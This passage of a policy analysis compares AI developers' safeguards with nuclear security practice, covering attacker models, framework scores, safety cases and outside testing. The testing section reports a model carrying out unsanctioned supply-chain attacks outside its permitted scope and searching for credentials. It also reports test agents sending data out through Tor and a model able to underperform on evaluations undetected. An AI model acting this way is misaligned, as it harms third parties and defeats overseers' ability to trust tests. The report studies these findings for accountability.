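| Access | Authorised people only | Few entrances, searches and trustworthiness checks | Fewer people still, who watch one another |
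| Detection | Some means of noticing intruders | Sensors along the barrier and an alarm station with staff at all times | Another layer of sensors and constant surveillance when people are present |
| Guards and response | Enough to deal with an intrusion | Guards on duty around the clock, backed by a response force | The same, with exercises such as mock attacks |

National rules can be more specific. American power reactors must keep at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times, and operators must test intrusion alarms at least every seven days. An inspector can check compliance with both rules by counting, but that doesn't establish that ten responders are enough, which depends on who might attack.

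### From a described attacker to a score

To decide how much protection is enough, a state first writes a design basis threat, a description of the adversary that protection must withstand. In the United States, this includes the number of attackers and their likely characteristics, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to evaluate every site it licenses. According to the Sandia National Laboratories training course *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), every design basis threat includes an insider. Analysts have to consider both insiders who help outsiders and insiders who act alone, because an employee may be able to bypass some of the protection.

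Analysts then draw the site as a series of areas around the target and list every way through each layer, such as a gate, a wall or a roof. A typical facility has hundreds of possible routes. For each route they estimate two probabilities. The probability of interruption is the chance that guards arrive in force before the attackers finish. The probability of neutralization is the chance that the guards then kill, capture or drive off the attackers, given that they have interrupted them. The effectiveness of protection on that route is

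P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralization)

Guards can interrupt an attack only if they detect it early enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guards need five minutes to reach the target. A sensor on the fence has a 50% chance of detecting an intruder who still needs eight minutes to finish. A sensor on the outer door has an 80% chance, with six minutes left. A sensor on the vault has a 95% chance, but with only three minutes left, so the guards would arrive too late for it to help. The probability of interruption is therefore the chance that at least one of the first two sensors detects the intruder, which is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If the guards would win 80% of the resulting fights, the protection on this route has an effectiveness of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

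A site's score is the score of its weakest route. If that route is through the roof and scores 0.5, the site scores 0.5, and better sensors on the fence won't raise it.

Multiplying the chance that guards interrupt an attack by the chance that they then win is sound as long as both describe the same attack. Guards who arrive one at a time at the last moment may interrupt the attackers and then lose. Because time was short, Matter's course taught students to take the chance of winning from a separate, crude computer model, but it called this method "now-discredited". In practice, analysts simulate whole attacks, and experts still choose the scenarios and data and interpret the results.

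Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, propose using simulations to give American reactors a numerical pass mark, which the NRC would set. Their team modelled the Monticello nuclear plant and ran each attack scenario up to 250 times, drawing at random whether each sensor noticed the attackers and whether each shot hit. They then reduced the share of wins to allow for the limited number of runs:

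P(effective) ≈ (wins ÷ runs) × (1 − 1 ÷ (2√runs))

A site that defeated all 250 simulated attacks would score only 96.8%. Pickrell and colleagues use this to argue that the NRC should not add a further safety margin when it sets the pass mark.

Their formula for sites with fewer than 33 results gives much higher scores for the same evidence. It divides the wins plus 0.5 by the tests plus one, so 32 wins in 32 exercises would score 98.5%, before a reduction for imperfect detection. If detection were nearly certain, a site could score higher with 32 perfect exercises than with 250 perfect simulations. But 32 perfect exercises can support a score of only about 91%, because no failures in n trials still leaves a possible failure rate of about 3/n. Comparing sites against a numerical pass mark would require a consistent way of counting evidence.

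Monticello's operator, Xcel Energy, supplied the attack scenarios for the pilot study, which is another limitation familiar from AI. Pickrell and colleagues suggest that in future the NRC should publish a list of threats and operators should write detailed scenarios for each, with live exercises to check the simulations.

### Mock attacks and the break-in at Y-12

In a live force-on-force exercise, a mock attack team tries to reach and "destroy" its targets while the site's guards try to stop it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* reports that 57 American plants had faced such tests by 1998, and that 27 (47%) had failed to stop the attackers from simulating damage that would cause a meltdown. These plants failed even though the owners had strengthened security before the tests. The Union is an advocacy group that wants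 stricter rules, but an inspection of fences and staffing lists would probably have missed these failures.

The NRC has led these force-on-force tests since 1991, and after the attacks of September 2001 Congress required one at every plant every three years. Under the Trump administration, the commission has voted to phase out the exercises it leads at operating reactors, Oil & Gas 360 reported. The NRC still covered force-on-force inspections in its annual security report for 2025.

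The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee stores bomb-grade uranium for the American weapons programme. It had fences, alarms and armed guards. Early on 28 July 2012, according to Oak Ridge Today, three anti-nuclear activists got into its high-security protected area, allegedly by cutting through three fences. They painted slogans and splashed human blood on the building that holds the uranium.

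The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the site. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) blames the breach on "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms", a failure to maintain critical security equipment, and too much reliance on compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes for equipment that isn't working.

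Such failures could greatly reduce effectiveness at the invented site above. If the sensor on the outer door is broken and guards dismiss half of the fence alarms as false, the probability of interruption falls from 0.9 to 0.25 and effectiveness falls from 0.72 to 0.2, although the effectiveness calculated from the plan on paper would still be 0.72.

The activists' break-in shows that people with far less skill than a trained attack team could get past several layers of security, because those layers all depended on staff to maintain the equipment and take alarms seriously. It doesn't establish that thieves would have succeeded, since the activists did not get inside the uranium building or try to steal anything.

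Correcting this was difficult. During a follow-up inspection, an inspector found a copy of the guards' knowledge test in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were due to take it. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that officials had to rewrite the test. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites a later inspector general's report that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without developing the required method for managing its security and access systems together.

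Anthropic's eleven-month gap on contractor traffic was a similar failure. To learn from Y-12, a developer would set off harmless test alarms on every product without warning the staff, and time the response.

### What AI developers have borrowed

Anthropic's 2023 policy loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which match laboratory precautions to the microbes that researchers handle. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and it requires only ordinary good practice. Level 4 is for deadly agents such as Ebola, and researchers work in air-supplied suits or through sealed cabinets. A laboratory without level 4 containment can't properly work with Ebola, and Anthropic applied the same logic to AI in its original commitment to pause.

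The analogy with biosafety levels is weaker for misuse. Those levels are mainly meant to prevent accidental infections and leaks, and microbes don't look for gaps in the rules. Experts can also rate a microbe from its record of infecting people, but a new AI model has no comparable record. Nuclear security is closer to the problem that ASL-3 addresses because it assumes an intelligent opponent.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* and OpenAI also borrow the nuclear industry's definition of defence in depth and its standard of rigour in safety cases. Neither uses the categories for nuclear material, so the comparison below is an inference from the two sets of rules.

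### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

| Question | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the level? | Measured weight, enrichment and radiation | Ability, estimated from tests |
| Who sets the thresholds? | States, by treaty and national law | Mostly the developer |
| Who describes the attacker? | The state | The developer |
| Who checks the protection? | A regulator or a government department | The developer, with some outside testers |
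| What does a thief take? | Material that goes missing from the stock | A copy, which leaves the original in place |
| Who has access? | A small number of vetted staff | Up to millions of users at once |
| How quickly does it change? | Slowly, as radioactivity declines | With each update, and each new jailbreak |

The treaty fixed the categories before anyone applied them to a particular shipment, and Revision 5 uses the same weights more than 30 years later. A plant manager who is short of guards can't decide that 5 kg of highly enriched uranium is Category II. But AI developers can rewrite their own thresholds, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done, sometimes for good reasons.

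Nuclear security can use stable thresholds because the danger of the material is stable. Two kilograms of plutonium are as useful to a thief now as in 1980. The nearest AI equivalent to weight is the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has abilities that call for extra duties. But developers get more ability from the same computing power as their methods improve, so a fixed limit gradually becomes a worse guide to danger. Updating it through a treaty amendment that takes nearly 11 years to come into force would be too slow.

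If the state described the attacker, AI developers could not choose easier ones to defend against. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dropped insiders from the threat it must withstand. A nuclear operator can't do this because the state defines the threat. An AI regulator could write a similar definition, called a design basis threat, without knowing how capable future models will be. It could specify, for example, a novice with six months and $10,000, a skilled jailbreaker with 50 accounts, and an employee with access to the model weights. Developers would still have to show that their safeguards withstand these people.

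American reactor operators also can't reduce the effectiveness of their security plans without going back to the regulator. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could not have excluded insiders on its own. Pickrell and colleagues criticise the reactor rule for producing a "ratcheting effect", in which any voluntary improvement becomes a permanent obligation, so operators hesitate to make one. AI developers might likewise promise less in the first place. A fixed minimum standard, with developers free to add and remove safeguards above it, would avoid this and is close to what Pickrell and colleagues want for reactors.

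As with nuclear material, AI monitoring is useful only if it detects a threat early enough for someone to stop it. OpenAI's monitors have 30 minutes to raise an alert, and its staff have another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so an hour could pass before anyone paused the activity. If an agent can finish a break-in in 40 minutes, staff could act too late even if the alert was accurate. OpenAI could publish how long the harmful actions in its threat model take, next to how long its staff take to stop them.

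A nuclear site's score can't be used as a pass mark for AI, however, because the number of attacks is very different. Attacks on nuclear sites are rare, and attackers who fail may die or go to prison. A site that stops 96.8% of attacks is well protected if it faces one attack a century. If it faced 100 independent attacks, it would have only about a 4% chance of stopping them all (0.968^100). Public AI models face far more than 100 attempts, and someone whose jailbreak fails can usually try again a minute later. But each attempt is much less dangerous than an armed assault, since a novice who gets one answer still has most of the work to do.

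Theft of model weights is the closest match to the nuclear case, because the weights sit in a few places behind guards and access controls, and people who try to steal them take real risks. But the nuclear rules assume that a state can notice missing material and try to get it back. An inventory wouldn't reveal that weights had been copied, and the developer can't recover every copy. If anything, this is a reason to protect the weights more strictly than a comparably dangerous quantity of uranium, and to count detection as a safeguard only if it happens before a copy leaves the building.

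## What do outside reviewers find missing, and what can they check?

Outsiders usually have only what an AI developer publishes to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient, so most systematic reviews score documents. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, can inspect the guards and alarms at a site.

### Scoring the promises

In 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases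 like "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores.

| Framework | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
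| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row shows that a company that copied the best existing promise on every point would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores can't all be because nobody knows what to promise. Governance has the most room for improvement, probably because banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to set up risk committees and audits. In risk analysis, even combining the best promises would score only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet.

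The scores on safeguards against misuse are particularly low. No company got more than 10% for setting a measurable threshold, or more than 25% for showing that its safeguards would meet its threshold. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside verification, and both left it optional. Stelling and colleagues' claim that no company specified a measurable safeguard threshold is too strong, because xAI's August 2025 framework limited the model to answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. They may have treated that limit as a measure of the model rather than of its safeguards.

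Stelling and colleagues found that most companies kept discretion over the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. Executives usually made the final decision. Several companies also judged risk relative to their rivals. Meta's threshold, for example, applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model was equally dangerous.

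Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders red-team its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft after releasing Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and began to allow comparisons with competitors in its deployment decisions.

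A change can be an improvement even if it weakens a promise, as when Anthropic abandoned its scaling buffer. Stelling and colleagues mainly object to changes made without a stated reason. In a later revision of their study, they noted that in 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, but had at least explained its reasoning at length.

Independent oversight was mostly missing. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies didn't mention internal audit of their AI risk management at all. Anthropic had committed to a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its procedures. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

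These scores cover only what the companies had written down, so they don't reflect good unwritten practices or broken promises. Companies also got credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality, so a threshold set far too high would still count. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the favourable ones are justified.

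Outside reviewers conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at letting outsiders hold them to account. Discretion helps companies learn, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best, but it also makes it hard for a regulator to determine whether a company broke its commitments.

### Grading the practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses more than companies' frameworks. Seven outside experts grade companies from A to F based on policies, test results, press reports and answers to a questionnaire. In the July edition, which covered nine companies, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

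The reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. They wanted quantitative thresholds that trigger stated responses, and they asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

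The reviewers also found gaps in the evidence behind release decisions. None of the companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, although Anthropic had run a small one for Claude Opus 4. Almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said some outside tests finished only after staff had been using the model widely. For a model that might act on its own, this leaves a period of risk that no outsider has examined.

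The two reviews sometimes rank companies differently. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described threats more concretely. The institute put Google DeepMind well ahead, largely because it also considered research and testing. SaferAI's ranking is more useful for learning what a company has promised, while the institute's gives a rough idea of how the company behaves.

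However, the Future of Life Institute can't verify the companies' claims either, and acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also says companies disclose too little for it to assess how well they protect their model weights. Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, and their individual grades are confidential, so it is hard to tell why a company received its grade. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, a policy position that provides little evidence about their safeguards. The evidence also stops at 3 June, before the releases of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

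### Whether AI safety cases deserve the name

Reviewers who want a better argument for release often ask for a safety case. In March 2026, Feakins and two colleagues at the University of York, which has a long tradition of safety engineering, objected that AI researchers have borrowed the term without the method. They point out that safety cases are usually recommended because of their record in industries such as nuclear power. That record supports AI safety cases only if they are similar enough to the ones used in those industries.

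Outside reviewers' main complaint is that AI developers start their safety cases too late. In aerospace, engineers build the safety case while they design the system and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and bird-strike testing is one check among many. In most AI safety cases, developers instead start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests found no unacceptable behaviour. This approach never requires them to explain why they trained the model as they did, or whether a different choice would have removed the danger.

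Feakins and colleagues also criticise how some arguments are built. One published template bases the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on test results, without explaining why those results establish it. OpenAI's public record for Astra has the same gap.

They would have a developer work through the following steps, and repeat them as the system changes:

1. Identify the hazards, meaning the possible sources of harm.
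2. Eliminate each hazard if possible.
3. Reduce the likelihood or severity of those that remain.
4. Record the residual risk, and have a named owner accept it or pay for further work.
5. Keep a log of hazards, and update the argument until the system is withdrawn.

For biological weapons, a developer would start by removing dangerous information from the training data. It can't remove all of it, so it would add refusal training. Because refusal training is imperfect, the developer would then add further protections and record the remaining risk. British safety law requires the owner to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means adding protection until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. To defend its safeguards on Astra under this test, OpenAI would have to describe them and explain why the next available safeguard wasn't worth the cost.

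The criticism matters more for a model's own unauthorized actions than for misuse. Classifiers against misuse sit outside the model, and a developer can build and test them after training. OpenAI's defence against unauthorized actions relies mainly on alignment, which training largely determines. In its release summary, OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from how it selected early training data to how it graded later training. A York-style safety case would have to describe those changes and explain why they should work in untested situations.

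The method has limits, some of which Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Risk assessments usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, so even a tiny probability of human extinction produces an enormous risk. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of the quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI. AI developers can rarely trace a refusal or a lapse to one choice in training, whereas an engineer can often trace a cracked turbine blade to a design decision. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on final tests than aerospace engineers do.

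None of the researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise appears to have published a direct reply. Feakins and colleagues concede that some of the papers they criticise mention development and monitoring after release, which partly answers their criticism. Other AI researchers doubt safety cases for different reasons. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that testing could stop once a developer has one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections describe badly made safety cases, which engineers call "paper safety". Their reply fairly describes what a safety case is meant to be, but it doesn't establish that companies under commercial pressure would produce good ones.

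### What outside testers did

Reviews of documents can't establish whether a safeguard works. For that, outsiders need access to the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has some of the deepest access. As a trusted testing partner, it can test models with developers' cyber classifiers switched off, though it cautions that these conditions do not reflect what the public gets. On 28 September 2026, it published a test of Astra in simulated networks. It reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the permitted scope. According to The Next Web, a pre-release Astra without the classifiers completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

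OpenAI's own decoy test gave the opposite impression, with Astra attacking in none of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol trying in 56%. Both results can be right, because the two scenarios differed. The 29.2% also counts completed attacks, and Astra, the better hacker, may complete attacks that Sol would start but fail to finish. Still, together the results suggest that how well Astra keeps to limits depends heavily on the situation, which is a good reason not to base a release decision on the developer's test alone.

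The public could easily have missed the disagreement, because OpenAI's release summary presents Astra as better at staying within its authorized scope and does not mention UK AISI. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, points out that the longer system card does report the institute's findings. It also notes that in OpenAI's simulation of internal programming work, Astra received fewer flags for misbehaviour overall but more for searching for credentials.

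Giving outside reviewers deep access carries its own security risks. On 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents in that evaluation had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes. OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of testing, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. On 1 October the institute described how it had tightened security and what work remained. A developer could reasonably cite such an incident as a reason to limit outsiders' access, although OpenAI's own evaluation had caused a worse one the same month.

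Other testers answered narrower questions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured offensive ability against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 30% on medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards on, so its results are more relevant to the product customers use.

METR has come closest to reviewing a developer's reasoning. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and broadly agreed that the risk was very low. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report didn't cover the company's case on weapons.

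The American government's testers are the hardest to assess, because the public knows of their praise for Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. The Commerce Department had nevertheless restricted the model, and the Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The government is the only outsider known to have overruled a developer's judgment on a release, and it published no standard that the safeguards had failed to meet.

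| Outside party | What it had access to | What it concluded | Did it judge sufficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, on Astra | Pre-release model, cyber classifiers off | More unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models | No, it supplied evidence |
| Irregular, on Astra | The model, on real software and hardware | Much stronger at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol | No, it measured ability |
| SecureBio, on Astra | A version with safeguards on | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse | No, it supplied evidence |
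| METR, on Anthropic | Reports on sabotage and automated research | Broad agreement on the 2025 sabotage report | For part of the argument |
| US government testers, on Fable 5 | Old and new safeguards | Extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic | Perhaps, but nothing is public |

In all the published cases, the developer decided what the outside evidence meant for the release.

Testers may soon also have to detect models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to. Astra had not done it unprompted, and its other alignment results were better than its predecessor's. But an outsider with only a few weeks and no view of the model's training would have difficulty noticing if a later model underperformed deliberately without being told to.

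### What stays secret

Anthropic kept the threat models for its ASL-3 report internal, OpenAI showed its three biological scenarios only to selected experts, and Google DeepMind publishes its reports separately from its safety cases. Much of this secrecy is justified because the details would help attackers.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to everything that companies withhold. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that two members of an internal safety panel objected to a release. Publishing a pass mark for red-teaming, such as a minimum of 100 hours of testing to find each jailbreak, might discourage attackers. Disclosing this kind of information mostly exposes the company to criticism, and readers need it to judge whether the company's decision was reasonable.

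A company can let a few cleared reviewers read everything, including the dangerous details, and publish their own verdict. Similarly, American nuclear regulators keep the full description of the expected attackers secret but use it to inspect every plant. The reviewers could also state whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's conclusion. Each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, but a handful adds very little when a large company's staff already have access.

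This arrangement depends on the reviewer's freedom to publish, which none of the twelve frameworks promised. The Future of Life Institute adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about their testers' independence. Payment alone doesn't disqualify a tester, because companies pay their financial auditors too. The bigger problem is that an AI developer can choose not to invite back a tester who criticized it, and the public would probably never know.

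### What laws and pledges add

The July index showed leading companies retreating from earlier safety promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggested that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting alternative. Several partial alternatives now exist.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they handle internal use, which gives outsiders a text to check conduct against. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to read one table. The law could encourage vague commitments, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "sufficiently minimize"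 risk than a promise to achieve a refusal rate of 95%.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers had to begin registering in November. The state would learn about failures such as the Hugging Face break-in from incident reports, but only after they happen. The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that developers already face or soon will. An audit requirement adds more than a publication requirement if the auditor checks both whether the company followed its own procedures and whether the safeguards work.

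The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Developers that sign its code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore read an unredacted safeguards report and check its claims against the model. The public may see little of this work, so its value for accountability will depend on whether the Commission explains its decisions.

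Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor could use it to check whether a company has the controls it claims, but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Trump had earlier promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord.

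The most promising pledge is to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator who works inside a company could check things that a visiting tester can't, such as whether the classifiers are running on every stream of traffic. They might have noticed Anthropic's contractor gap well before eleven months had passed. They could also examine a model before staff use it widely, and compare the internal safeguards report with the published summary.

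How much the pledge adds depends on terms it doesn't specify, including who chooses the evaluators, what they can read, and whether they can publish a disagreement. Even with good terms, a company that has only promised to host evaluators can release a model over their objections. By the end of November, both companies had gone further and proposed safeguard rules for the whole industry.
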